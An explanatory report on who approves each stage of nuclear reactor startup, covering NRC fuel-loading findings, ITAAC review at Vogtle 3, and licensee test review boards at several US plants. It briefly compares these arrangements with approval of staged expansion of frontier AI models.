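# Regulator sign-off and licensee self-certification at reactor startup hold points, compared with approval of frontier AI expansion

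## Startup stages, hold points and the parties who can decide

A newly built nuclear reactor reaches full power in stages. The operating company first tests the pumps, valves and controls with no fuel in the reactor. It then loads the fuel, starts a chain reaction at almost no power, and raises the power step by step, pausing to run tests and study the results. Someone has to decide that the plant is ready before each stage. In the United States, the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decides whether fuel may be loaded. After that, the company mostly approves its own test results, notifies the NRC and continues while government inspectors watch. Some other countries require the regulator's permission at the later stages too. A similar question of who should approve each step has come up for the most capable AI models, whose use developers can also widen in steps.

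### The startup sequence

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, uranium fuel heats water that high pressure keeps liquid. That water heats a separate circuit, where steam forms and drives a turbine. Neutrons keep the chain reaction going, and operators control it by absorbing neutrons with control rods, which move in and out of the core, and with boron dissolved in the pressurized water.

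The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68, 2013) describes the tests that the NRC staff expects at each stage. Compliance is voluntary, but a company that uses other methods has to show that they meet the regulations. The international counterpart is *Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), a set of recommendations from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based on practice in its member states.

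Preoperational tests begin when construction is essentially complete. Crews first run the systems cold to check pressures, flow rates and valve timing, then run them hot under conditions close to those of real operation. The dangers at this stage are those of any large industrial plant, such as steam and high-voltage electricity. Nuclear risk begins when the fuel arrives. The IAEA's *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2023 report written mainly for countries new to nuclear power, treats the delivery of fresh fuel to the site as a significant change in risk and calls for storage, security and emergency arrangements to be in place beforehand.

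Fuel loading adds the possibility of an accidental chain reaction, so the crew monitors neutrons with detectors throughout and compares the readings with predicted values. The procedure specifies in advance what to do if they differ. Under the NRC guide, a senior licensed operator should supervise the loading directly and have no other duties at the time. There should also be an independent check that each piece of fuel is in the right place.

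Once the core is full, the crew checks that it can shut the reactor down before starting a chain reaction. These pre-critical tests include timing the scram, the rapid insertion of the control rods that shuts the reactor down. If a rod's time is more than two standard deviations from the average for all the rods, the crew retests that rod, for example three more times. Other tests cover coolant leaks, vibration and the automatic protection system. The hazard is still an accidental chain reaction, but the core is now complete and the rods are being moved.

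Initial criticality is the first time the reactor sustains a chain reaction. Operators typically withdraw control rods and then dilute the boron, comparing the neutron count with their forecast as they go. The new danger is that power could climb faster than they can respond. The procedure must therefore keep the reactor period, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7, at or above roughly 30 seconds. At that limit, a tenfold rise takes a little over a minute. The IAEA also notes that once nuclear testing has begun, some of the material in the reactor is, for practical purposes, permanently radioactive.

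Low-power testing follows, normally below 5% of rated power (the plant's full licensed output). The reactor now makes its own heat, so crews can test equipment that had no adequate heat source before. They measure how strongly the control rods slow the reaction and map the neutrons across the core, which can reveal a fuel assembly in the wrong place or a rod that has come loose from its drive. Radioactive fragments of split atoms, called fission products, begin to build up in the fuel. They keep giving off heat after shutdown, so from this stage on the plant needs working cooling even when the reactor is off.

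Power ascension takes the reactor from there to full power, with most tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Each increase adds heat that must be removed and fission products that an accident could release. Crews also test the plant with deliberate disturbances. At 10 to 20% power, they cut off the turbine generator and the outside electricity supply together. At 50%, they check the core with one strong control rod fully inserted. At 100%, they trip the turbine and, in a separate test, disconnect the plant from its electrical load.

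The order of the startup stages follows the IAEA's rule that a plant should be exposed to less onerous conditions before more onerous ones. The NRC adds that plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. But some tests can only be done at high power, such as checking how the main steam valves close against a high flow of steam or how the plant responds to a full loss of load. Whoever approves a stage, whether the regulator or the company, must therefore always use calculations and results from lower power to predict how the plant will behave at higher power.

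Raising power slowly also makes repairs easier. The NRC guide says crews can more readily correct design and construction faults found during power ascension if the reactor has produced little power and so has accumulated few fission products. Repair workers then face less radiation and have less leftover heat to manage. But the guide also calls for power ascension to be orderly and expeditious, and warns that a company that cannot finish in a reasonable time may have a poor design or weak operating and maintenance staff. Past schedules typically allowed at least nine months or so for preoperational tests and three for everything from fuel loading onward.

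### Hold points

A hold point is a stage at which work must stop until a named person or body agrees it may continue. The IAEA recommends hold points especially where the next activity is irreversible or would make the previous one hard to check. Fuel loading and initial criticality are standard examples. The IAEA distinguishes hold points from witness points, which are activities the regulator wants to watch, such as an emergency exercise. Work may continue past a witness point without permission, but the regulator can still demand a halt if the activity goes badly.

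The term "hold point" does not by itself specify who has to agree before startup continues. In the IAEA's 2023 report, the agreement may come from the licensee's own organization, the regulator, or both. The NRC guide uses the term for pauses that the licensee sets for itself, at a minimum at about 25, 50 and 75% power. In Canada, hold points are conditions of the licence, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's web page *Regulatory hold points*. The IAEA (2026) draft revision of its licensing guide is close to the Canadian usage and refers to hold points or required licensing actions set by national law or regulation. Two plants with hold points at the same stages can therefore need agreement from different parties to proceed.

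### The parties, and four meanings of approval

The licensee is the company that holds the reactor's licence and is legally responsible for its safety. Under the IAEA's safety principles it cannot delegate that responsibility, so it remains responsible even if a regulator signs a test report. The reactor vendor designs and supplies the plant and knows the design best. The NRC wants the principal design organizations to help set the acceptance criteria, which define what results count as a pass. A vendor also has a commercial interest in handing over a finished plant.

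The NRC writes the rules, issues the licences and inspects. *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (White and Lutz, 2024) explains that the agency's standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of workers, the public and the environment, and describes two main routes to a licence. Under Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, a company gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. Under Part 52, it gets one combined licence to build and operate, but the NRC must make a further finding before fuel loading. These rules may change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the agency had proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing.

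Resident inspectors are NRC employees based at the plants they inspect. The agency started the programme in 1978 and had about 150 resident inspectors in late 2022, with at least two at each plant and some at construction sites, according to the NRC. They read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and talk to staff who have safety concerns. To protect their objectivity, the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and limits them to seven years at any one plant. The NRC (2026) announced in March that changes to its oversight of operating reactors would cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38%, while keeping at least two residents at each plant.

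People say that all these parties "approve" a stage, but the word can refer to quite different powers. A good way to distinguish these powers is to ask what happens if the party does nothing.

If a party has the power to release a hold point, work stays stopped until it does so. *Tokamak assembly hold point* (Perrier, 2022) describes an example from ITER, the international fusion machine under construction in France. In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator wrote that it could not release the hold point for assembling the machine on 1 February as planned, and asked for clarifications. ITER is not a power reactor and this was a construction step, but some countries use the same mechanism at reactor startup.

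If an adviser says nothing, someone else still makes the decision, but may have less information. CNSC staff inspect the plant and review technical documents, then make recommendations about removing a hold point that the Commission has set. The IAEA reports that in some countries the regulator itself only advises, and a minister or even the president grants the operating licence. The agency adds that these officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge the plant's safety, which gives the regulator's advice a good deal of weight in practice.

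When a party is only notified of a decision, work continues whether or not anyone reads the report. Notification still creates a dated record and gives the recipient a chance to object, but an objection has an effect only if the recipient also has the power to stop the work. A regulator with that power can halt a step but does not have to approve each one. Work continues unless it intervenes, so it has to notice a problem in time and be willing to act, often against a company that has crews waiting and a schedule to keep. If prior permission is required, the company has to make its case before work can proceed.

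### The arrangements

Four arrangements combine these powers in different ways. Under self-certification, the licensee decides whether the conditions for the next stage are met. Under a notification condition, the licence also requires the licensee to report completing one stage before starting the next, but the licensee need not wait for the regulator to reply. Under regulator sign-off, the licensee may not start the next stage until the regulator gives permission. Under third-party review, a body independent of both the licensee's project team and the regulator examines the evidence.

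| Arrangement | Who decides | Role of outsiders | If the outsiders stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Licensee | Regulator inspects and can order a stop | Work continues |
| Self-certification with a notification condition | Licensee | Regulator also receives a report before the next stage | Work continues once the report is in |
| Regulator sign-off | Regulator, after the licensee has satisfied itself | Regulator reviews the case and gives or withholds permission | Work stays stopped |
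| Independent third-party review | Depends on the reviewer's mandate | Reviewer advises, or must agree | Work continues if the reviewer only advises, and stops if its agreement is a condition |

The licensee makes its own judgement in every row. Even where a regulator signs off, the company must first satisfy itself that the plant is ready, so sign-off adds a second decision to the company's. The company may check less carefully, though, when it knows that someone else will check afterwards. The IAEA's rules on safety analysis guard against one form of this problem. The regulator carries out its own verification, and the operating company may not count this as part of its independent check.

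Third-party review is the least clearly defined of the four, because it depends on who appoints the reviewer and what the reviewer can do. Some regulators delegate part of their checking at hold points to recognized inspection organizations, which act on the regulator's behalf. A licensee can also set up its own oversight, and *Independent Oversight of Commissioning in Nuclear New Build Projects* (2024), from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), offers a framework for doing so at any new plant. Such a reviewer may not be bound by the startup team's schedule but may still have no power to stop a test.

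Countries mix these arrangements, and the mix can change between stages. The IAEA records that regulators' reviews and inspections during startup vary by country. It reports that some regulators approve the whole test programme and set the hold points, and that passing a hold point requires an agreement in some countries and formal approval in others. The United States requires the regulator's decision before fuel loading and relies mainly on the licensee's decision afterwards.

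Developers can also expand frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in steps. A company can give a model to its own staff, then to a few customers, then to the public. It can connect the model to more tools, let it run longer without a person checking its work, or relax a safeguard. Any of these expansions may reveal a fault that earlier tests could not have revealed. As at a reactor, the company that wants to go ahead usually runs many of the tests and holds much of the evidence, which is why people ask whether somebody else should have to agree. But a reactor's startup sequence ends at its rated power, and engineers can calculate beforehand what their instruments should read at half that power. A model's expansion has no equivalent endpoint, and unless a law or contract defines the steps, the developer chooses what counts as one. The developer can usually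 withdraw access if something goes wrong, but not after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download and keep.

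## Deciding that fuel may be loaded

A US company with permission to build a nuclear plant can construct it and run the tests that need no fuel without waiting for the NRC to approve each result. It cannot load fuel until the NRC agrees. The NRC does this under Part 50 by issuing an operating licence, and under Part 52 by finding that the finished plant has passed the checks listed in its combined licence.

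### The late operating licence under Part 50

A construction permit leaves much of the safety case for later. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, had not finished designing its new reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee when it applied for the permit. According to *Initial Test Program*, a chapter of the NRC staff's review, the staff accepted TVA's preliminary test plans and put off several questions until the operating licence, including which equipment is important enough to test and how TVA will show that individual valves open, close and seal. A company that builds under Part 50 therefore risks finishing a plant and then having to wait, or make changes, before running it.

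In the past, the NRC usually authorized a plant to operate in two steps. It first issued a low-power licence, typically for up to 5% of rated power, which let the company load fuel and do some physics tests. It authorized full power once the company had shown it could run the plant within its design and licence. Satorius (2015), in *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Unit 2*, described this history to the NRC's commissioners and pointed out that the regulations did not require two steps.

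Up to five commissioners, together called the Commission, head the NRC. In a policy statement of September 1981, the Commission let the director of the agency's reactor office authorize fuel loading and low-power testing without its approval if nobody was contesting the licence, but it kept the full-power decision for itself. The commissioners could therefore see some results from the running reactor before they voted. The NRC could also withdraw permission at the earlier step, as it did in 1981 when it suspended the low-power licence for Diablo Canyon in California.

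Watts Bar 2, also in Tennessee, departed from the old practice. Lochbaum (2015) recounts in *NRC Issues Operating License for Watts Bar Unit 2* that TVA had held a construction permit for it since 1973 and had stopped work several times. Satorius, then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to let the reactor office's director issue a full-power licence straight away. TVA had run the similar Unit 1 for almost 20 years, the two units shared some systems, and TVA had not asked for a low-power licence. According to the NRC, the Commission agreed on 26 May 2015 and the agency issued the licence on 22 October. That one licence covered fuel loading, low-power tests and operation at higher power levels.

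The Commission still voted on full power at Watts Bar 2, but about five months before TVA could load fuel. It relied on the neighbouring reactor's record instead of low-power results from the new one. That is reasonable when the two plants are so alike, but it would be harder to justify for the Clinch River reactor, which has safety features that no operating plant has yet demonstrated.

After the vote, the director still had to decide whether the plant was ready and make the findings that the regulations require, using a readiness report from the NRC's regional office, a letter from the agency's expert advisory committee on reactor safety, and the recommendation of an internal group that oversaw the project. The staff also had to resolve every open licensing question. By the end of March 2015, inspectors had closed 471 of the 553 items on their list, and most of the rest depended on work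 TVA had not finished. Outsiders could also try to intervene. An environmental group, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, asked in February 2015 to reopen the case over TVA's earthquake analysis, and a licensing board refused in April. The NRC (2015) reported spending more than 200,000 hours on reviews and inspections over eight years.

### The checks in a combined licence

Under Part 52, most issues are settled before construction. The NRC approves the design and the site, and writes the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) into the combined licence. By law, these must be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, in line with the licence and the NRC's rules. The sufficiency requirement protects the company, because the NRC has little room to make new demands at the end if the plant passes every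 check.

An ITAAC consists of a commitment about the design, a check the company must perform, and a result that counts as a pass. One at the Vogtle plant in Georgia required protective coatings inside the containment building to have a dry density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) describes one batch that measured 99.88. The company had to write a report justifying its use, and the NRC had to review it. Criteria are fixed years in advance to make them hard to dispute, but they are just as rigid when the shortfall is trivial.

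The company carries out the checks itself. Section 52.99 of the regulations then requires it to send the NRC four kinds of notice:

| Notice | When the company sends it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Closure notice | After completing an ITAAC | How the company did the check and why the result is a pass |
| Post-closure notice | When new information materially changes the basis for a closure notice | Why the plant still passes |
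| Uncompleted notice | At least 225 days before planned fuel loading | How the company will complete each remaining ITAAC |
| All-complete notice | After the last ITAAC | A statement that all ITAAC are complete |

The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, which gives the reasons for the decision on Vogtle Unit 3, explains that staff read every closure notice. Each notice had to explain the method and cover the whole ITAAC, in enough detail for a reader who knew the field to follow the reasoning. A statement that the plant had passed a test was not enough. The reviewer also confirmed that the ITAAC in the notice matched the licence word for word, that inspectors had finished any planned inspections of it, and that the company had dealt with whatever they found. If a notice fell short, the company had to send a new one.

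Even a careful review of a notice tests only the company's account of its own work. The NRC states that these reviews did not independently verify that the company had done the checks properly. Inspectors were responsible for verifying that, and they covered a sample.

The staff chose the sample by scoring each ITAAC on how much assurance inspecting it would give, and selecting those that scored 0.4 or more. At first they also included every ITAAC on security, emergency planning and design details that the licence had left open. After later changes, including a 2020 revision that removed duplicate inspections, the sample came to about 37% of Unit 3's ITAAC. Inspectors also compared some closure notices with the records behind them, visited suppliers' factories and examined how the company found and fixed its own mistakes.

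The approach assumes that if the inspected work is sound and the company reliably catches its own errors, the work the NRC did not inspect is probably sound too. The results at Unit 3 mostly support this. Inspectors made 121 findings, and all but two were in the lowest category of significance. Sixty-four findings related to an ITAAC, and the staff checked that the company had corrected each problem or had it under control.

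The two more serious findings came from a special inspection in 2021. Workers had installed safety-related electrical cables too close to other cables, and supports meant to withstand earthquakes had widespread faults. The company had failed to identify and correct these problems promptly, and its own investigation concluded that project leaders had not fully applied the quality rules. The NRC did not tie either finding to a particular ITAAC, so a regulator checking only that list might have missed both. Inspectors caught them about a year before fuel loading, but it is unknown how many other faults their sample missed.

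Choosing the targets in advance also caused practical trouble because construction schedules kept changing. Nist and Lopez-Santiago describe inspectors "chasing" selected ITAAC and losing time when the work slipped. They recommend that inspectors choose representative work as it becomes available. The pandemic made inspection harder, and Nieh (2020), in *Status of Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria Closure*, reported that construction inspectors were working mainly remotely and going to the site for the most important or unusual activities.

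### Vogtle 3, August 2022

Unit 3 was the first reactor to go through the whole Part 52 process. The NRC issued its combined licence in February 2012 with 875 ITAAC, of which 819 came from the standard design and 56 were specific to the site. The operating company, Southern Nuclear, found the paperwork excessive and asked for a series of licence amendments that merged some ITAAC and deleted duplicates, leaving 398 by the end. This reduced the number of notices, but some of the merged ITAAC were so large that they stayed open until near the end of construction, even though the company had finished parts of them much earlier.

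A backlog was therefore likely. At the end of August 2020, the staff had verified 142 closure notices and were still waiting for 254. They arranged for six dedicated reviewers and about two dozen reserves to handle a rush in the last 60 days. They also read the company's plans for the unfinished checks, though the rules did not require it, to find disagreements about method early. This did not catch every disagreement. Southern Nuclear thought that an ITAAC on controlling access to the site required only a look at the barriers, while the NRC staff meant it to show that the equipment worked. The company eventually ran the tests.

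Completed ITAAC could still be revisited. In NRC's *Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* (2020), a public notice about a batch of completed ITAAC, the staff reserved the right to reopen any of them if new information suggested a mistake. Unit 3 needed three post-closure notices, two of which related to design changes that included raising each level of the turbine building by three feet.

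The NRC's *Construction Reactor Oversight Process Resources* (2023) reports 34,300 hours of direct inspection for Unit 3, including 19,300 on ITAAC and 12,000 on the company's programmes, such as quality assurance. The ITAAC work ran 29% over its original estimate for Unit 3 and 32% under its estimate for Unit 4, a second reactor of the same design on the same site.

Direct hours are a small part of the total because they leave out travel, report writing and licensing work. Nist and Lopez-Santiago estimate that the NRC charged Southern Nuclear for about 320,000 hours on the two units between 2011 and 2023. They add roughly 1.08 million hours whose cost the agency recovered through annual fees on operating reactors, though they are less confident that all of that time was spent on Vogtle.

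The decision took less than a week. Section 52.103(g) of the regulations forbids Southern Nuclear to operate the plant, which includes loading fuel, until the NRC finds that all the acceptance criteria are met. The company sent its all-complete notice on 29 July 2022. On 1 August, Andrea Veil, the director of the reactor office, told the commissioners in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* (2022) that the staff was ready to make the finding. She then signed the NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022), a short document that took effect on 3 August.

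The commissioners did not vote, because they had delegated this finding to the staff in 2013. Under the old Part 50 practice, a director could authorize low-power testing and the Commission decided on full power. At Vogtle, a director's signature allowed operation up to full power, subject to the licence terms.

Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC did not unnecessarily delay construction. This is the agency's judgement of its own work, but the dates do show that a finished plant did not have to wait for NRC approval. The last step could be quick because the agency's staff had been reviewing and inspecting for a decade.

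On the day of the finding, Bowman wrote to Southern Nuclear that it could now operate Unit 3 under its licence and that the ITAAC were no longer regulatory requirements (*Finding That All Acceptance Criteria Are Met*, 2022). Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, announced in a press release that Southern Nuclear needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin the startup sequence (*Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, 2022).

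Georgia Power's statement was accurate, but Veil wrote in the memo that the company still had to comply with the applicable licence conditions and the technical specifications, which are the plant's operating limits, before loading fuel. The finding did not verify compliance with either, and it did not depend on inspections of operating programmes such as fire protection and radiation protection, except for emergency planning. Inspectors examined those programmes separately, and Veil reported that all the ones needed for fuel loading were in place or on track. The licence also required Southern Nuclear to notify the NRC at later stages, but no further stage of startup had to wait for the NRC to declare itself satisfied.

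### What nobody can check before there is fuel

Because a plant must pass all its ITAAC before it operates, no ITAAC can depend on the reactor operating, or even on its having fuel. One at Vogtle broke this principle by accident. It required an inspection of the protective sheaths on certain temperature-sensor cables as installed in the plant, but workers could not install the sensors until after they had loaded the fuel. In 2021, Southern Nuclear asked to remove the requirement to inspect the sheaths in place. The NRC agreed, and so made its finding without an inspection of the installed sheaths.

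The larger gaps come from physics. Measurements in low-power testing need a chain reaction, and nothing else on the site can produce as much heat as a reactor at full power.

If pressure rises too far in the Clinch River reactor design, isolation condensers, which are heat exchangers in pools of water, turn steam from the reactor back into liquid. Older designs use relief valves instead. Engineers have tested a full-scale prototype of the heat exchanger. They have also modelled how the returning water mixes with steam above the core, and compared the model with scaled-down experiments. But only a test during startup will show how much heat the installed condensers remove, and whether water flows through the real core as the model predicts.

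Before fuel loading, the NRC can judge whether the company has built the plant it approved, but it has to rely on analysis to predict how that plant will behave once a chain reaction is running. If the analysis is wrong, a reactor could meet every ITAAC and still respond unexpectedly at power. The old two-step practice reduced this reliance on analysis only a little, because the commissioners had only low-power results when they voted.

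### The rule under Part 53

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a third set of licensing rules that companies can use instead of Parts 50 and 52. It leaves the fuel-loading decision with the regulator. *Subpart H—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), offers versions of both older routes.

A company that starts with a construction permit then needs an operating licence. The NRC can grant it once construction is substantially complete, after a report from its advisory committee, and can attach conditions to cover unfinished work. The rule does not require a separate low-power licence, although the NRC can set whatever limits it considers necessary.

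A company with a combined licence submits the same four kinds of notice as under Part 52 and may not operate until the Commission finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria. The rule applied at Vogtle also required a finding by the Commission, and Veil's signature satisfied that requirement.

Members of the public can object before that finding. The NRC must announce the intended operation at least 180 days before planned fuel loading, and people whose interests it may affect have 60 days from the announcement to ask for a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant has failed or will fail one of the criteria, and explain how the failure would endanger the public. Even if the Commission grants a hearing, it must let the plant run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection during that period.

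Part 53 also covers reactors that arrive from a factory already fuelled. Their deadlines for ITAAC notices count back from the day the company plans to start removing the devices that prevent a chain reaction. When the NRC issues the combined licence, it can settle some of the acceptance criteria, including those that come with a factory-built reactor's manufacturing licence, and then does not have to revisit them before startup.

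## Reviewing test results inside the company

Once the NRC has allowed a company to load fuel, the company mostly decides when the reactor is ready for each higher power level. Its engineers run the tests and compare the results with limits they agreed beforehand. At many plants, a test review board with members from the company and often its main contractors then examines the results. A senior manager at the plant gives the final permission.

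Under Section C.8 of the NRC startup guide, Regulatory Guide 1.68, people designated by the company should evaluate and approve the relevant results at each of the company's own hold points before power rises again. The section gives the NRC no part in releasing these hold points. For pressurized-water reactors, the minimum is hold points at about 25, 50 and 75% power. In a boiling-water reactor, where steam forms inside the reactor, power also depends on how fast water flows through the core, so the hold points go at suitable combinations of power and flow.

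The company chooses its own reviewers, but under the guide, they should look beyond individual test results. After testing at each power level, the test team should confirm whether testing can proceed, taking into account any unusual behaviour in the core, signs of instability, radiation doses to workers and the public, and radioactive releases to air and water. The people who will operate the plant should help evaluate the results. The company may do a less intensive review of equipment that matters less to safety.

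The 2013 edition of the guide was still the latest in February 2026, according to the NRC's list of such guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. In 2023, NRC staff decided to revise it, mainly to merge it with two related guides and match newer international standards. They knew of no problems with its technical content, and none of the changes they listed concerned hold points.

### One result at Vogtle

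The NRC's *Initial Test Programs*, a chapter of the staff's review of the licence application for Vogtle Units 3 and 4, describes how Southern Nuclear planned to handle test results. Those results might come from a test in which the crew brings the reactor to 50% power, fully inserts one strong control rod, and measures how the neutrons are distributed across the core.

The company has to decide what counts as a pass before the test begins, which prevents reviewers from choosing a limit that they know the plant has met. It writes the acceptance criteria into the test procedure, with help from the organization that designed the equipment, and gives the approved procedure to NRC inspectors about 60 days before using it. Under the NRC guide, the criteria should allow for the uncertainties in the plant's accident calculations. Otherwise, a reactor could pass the test while its true condition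 was outside the range that the calculations covered.

A startup engineer then checks the measurements and determines whether they meet the criteria. The result goes to the Joint Test Working Group, Vogtle's test review board. Its members come from the plant's operations group, Westinghouse (which designed the reactor), the architect-engineer (the firm responsible for engineering and construction at the site), and the groups that support the tests. Westinghouse can judge whether an unexpected neutron distribution points to a faulty core or a poor prediction. Operators can report how the plant behaved during the measurement.

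The working group reviews and approves individual results. The plant manager approves the results of the startup phase as a whole, after the group and other qualified staff have evaluated them. Before moving from one major phase to the next, the company also has to confirm that it has completed every required test and can run the next set safely. This check matters because a reactor can pass every test it has taken and still be unready for the next phase, for example if the crew has postponed a test of equipment it will soon rely on.

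The NRC does not vote on the results, but it influenced the company's plan for reviewing them. The plan came from an earlier application for the Bellefonte plant in Alabama, which used the same reactor design. In June 2008 the Bellefonte applicant told the NRC that the standard design documents already covered how testing would be organized. NRC staff found this information insufficient and in December asked who would be in charge, what authority each group would have and how the company would review results. The applicant supplied the details in January 2009, and Vogtle's application later adopted them.

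The startup test programme could still change after it was approved. Federal rules allow a company to make some changes without asking first, and Southern Nuclear proposed a licence condition under which it would report changes within a month of making them. The NRC could therefore learn of a change after the crew had already used it.

### When a result misses its criterion

If a test result at Vogtle falls outside its limits, the company notifies the organization responsible for the design and enters the problem in its corrective action programme, the system it uses to record faults, assign repairs and track them to completion. The crew repeats the test after the repair if necessary. Plants often call the record of the problem a test exception, which can also cover a test that the crew could not finish or did not need to run.

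A repair can invalidate earlier test results. The safety report for Unit 3 of Millstone Power Station (2023), in Connecticut, therefore required the crew to repeat all earlier tests on the affected part of a system unless the plant's test review board specifically waived them. If an earlier test had an unresolved problem, the crew needed the board's authorization before starting any test that depended on that earlier test. The request had to include a technical justification, and the board recorded its decision in the minutes.

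The company can also accept a result that misses its criterion. The NRC asks companies to use the startup report, which summarizes the whole test programme, to justify accepting any system or component that does not match the design predictions or performance requirements. This option is reasonable because the prediction may have been wrong and the measured value may still be safe. But it is harder to review than an ordinary pass, because the reviewers have to decide whether the explanation is good enough when everyone at the site would like them to accept it.

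The NRC may receive the startup report well after the reactor has gone to higher power. Vogtle's plan tied the reports to three dates: nine months after initial criticality, 90 days after the end of the test programme and 90 days after the start of commercial operation. Inspectors can read the underlying test records sooner, but during power ascension only the company's own reviewers have to accept the explanation before power rises.

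A company could also get around a failed test by changing the criterion. At Millstone, the test supervisor and the shift supervisor could make minor changes to a procedure on the spot and get written approval within 14 days. But a change to a startup test's acceptance criteria, or a significant change to its scope or method, needed the same approvals as the original procedure before the crew could use the changed version. If the two supervisors disagreed about whether a change was minor, they had to treat it as major.

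Some limits require the crew to stop before a review board could meet. During fuel loading at the South Texas plant, once the first eight fuel assemblies were in place, the crew had to stop if the neutron count unexpectedly doubled on all responding detectors after a single loading step, or rose fivefold on any one of them. It also had to stop if the boron concentration fell by more than 20 parts per million between successive samples, and could not continue until someone had explained the drop. Such rules work well for fast-moving hazards with a clear warning sign. Most power-ascension results are harder to interpret, and holding power steady at a plateau gives people time to debate them.

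### South Texas and Millstone

Houston Lighting & Power, which ran the test programme at the South Texas plant, also had a joint board, the Joint Test Group, but used it for a different part of the startup, to review the procedures and results of tests done before fuel loading. The plant's safety report, which the NRC publishes, lists the group's members as the company's startup manager, representatives of its operations and engineering departments, an engineer from Bechtel (the architect-engineer), and Westinghouse's site manager. The startup manager chaired the group and had the final say on its recommendations.

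Once fuel was in the reactor, the operations department took over the review of test results. The reactor support manager checked each completed test and sent it to the plant engineering manager for evaluation. The plant manager then approved raising power to the next plateau. The company set hold points at about 30, 50 and 75% power as a minimum, with further test plateaus at 90% for Unit 1 and at full power for both units.

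Westinghouse reviewed the low-power and power-ascension procedures for Unit 1 before they were used, and its staff helped with the tests when needed. But the safety report does not give Westinghouse or Bechtel a formal role in reviewing the results. South Texas therefore had a broad joint board for tests without fuel and a narrower internal review for tests on a running reactor, whereas Vogtle's plan kept the designers involved throughout.

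The narrower review was also less independent, because both reviewers were judging work they had helped to organize. The reactor support manager prepared the startup procedures, supervised the tests and reviewed the data. He reported to the plant engineering manager, who provided the test directors and was responsible for the programme's technical direction.

When a test deliberately disturbed the plant and engineers had realistically calculated what should happen, the reviewers compared the result with that calculation instead of the plant's accident analysis. Accident analyses are often based on pessimistic assumptions, so a plant can do better than they predict even if the engineers have misunderstood something. A realistic prediction is harder to meet, and when the plant doesn't meet it, the reviewers have something to investigate.

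Millstone kept its joint board for the startup tests. At least one person from outside the department that ran a test had to evaluate the results, and the evaluator's comments became part of the official record. The startup supervisor then accepted the test as complete and sent it to the Joint Test Group, which included the main design organizations. It then went to the Plant Operations Review Committee, a group of the company's own supervisors, and finally to the Unit 3 superintendent.

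The superintendent chaired both the Joint Test Group and the committee before giving final acceptance, so this long series of checks was less independent than it looks. The startup supervisor, who was responsible for running the test programme, could chair the Joint Test Group in the superintendent's absence. Members could still object, and the designers did not work for the superintendent, but anyone who wanted to overturn the superintendent's view would have had to do so in meetings the superintendent normally chaired.

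### One plateau at Susquehanna

Rausch (2011), in *Extended Power Uprate Master Test Procedure*, sent the NRC a detailed plan for Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. Rausch was the chief nuclear officer of PPL Susquehanna, which operated the plant. PPL was carrying out a power uprate on the existing reactor, an increase in the maximum power that its licence allows. The new limit was 3,952 megawatts of heat. The last steps of an uprate resemble those of a first startup because operators are taking the reactor to power levels it has not reached before.

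PPL divided the power increase into plateaus at 94.4, 97.5 and 100% of the new maximum. One of its main concerns was the steam dryer, a metal structure above the core that removes water droplets from the steam. A higher steam flow can make it vibrate and eventually crack. PPL planned to reach and review the 97.5% plateau as follows:

1. With the reactor limited to 94.4%, the reviewers and the plant manager approve the results from that plateau. Seven managers and supervisors, from departments such as maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, sign to confirm that their groups have finished the work needed for higher power.
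2. The plant manager gives permission to go up to 97.5%, and the shift supervisors remove the administrative hold at 94.4%. They keep another hold in place at 97.5%.
3. Operators raise power by no more than 1% an hour. After each increase, the crew records vibrations and inspects the plant, using remote equipment for areas that people cannot enter.
4. At the plateau, operators keep power between 97 and 97.5% while engineers make two three-minute recordings from strain gauges on the main steam pipes. The engineers check that the gauges are working, then compare the readings with the acceptance criteria.
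5. The crew completes the rest of the tests for that power level, including tests of the pressure controls, the water-level controls and the turbine valves.
6. The test programme director confirms that every test has either succeeded or has an exception report, and that someone has decided how to deal with each exception.
7. The director prepares a review record for the plant's test review board, its operations review committee and the plant manager.

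PPL used two levels of acceptance criteria. In the test of the pressure controls, for example, engineers changed the pressure setting slightly and watched the plant settle. Both levels limited the decay ratio, which is the size of one swing divided by the size of the swing before it. Level 1 required a ratio below 1, which means that the swings are shrinking, and Level 2 required a ratio of 0.5 or less.

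The third swing after the first is 73% as large as the first if the ratio is 0.9, and 12.5% as large if the ratio is 0.5. If the crew measures 0.6, the plant is stable and has met Level 1, but it has missed Level 2 because it is settling more slowly than the designers wanted. The crew might adjust the controls and repeat the test. If the problem remained, the reviewers would have to decide whether it had to be fixed before the next increase or could wait.

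PPL's reviewers judged their own plant, but they could not choose how to respond to some Level 1 failures. If a strain reading from the steam pipes went above the Level 1 curve, PPL had to reduce power until the reading was acceptable. It then had to resolve the discrepancy, document that the steam dryer was still sound and send the evidence to the NRC before raising power again. Under the licence, PPL also needed the NRC's approval to loosen the Level 1 criteria, the method for setting the stress limits or the approximate size of the power steps.

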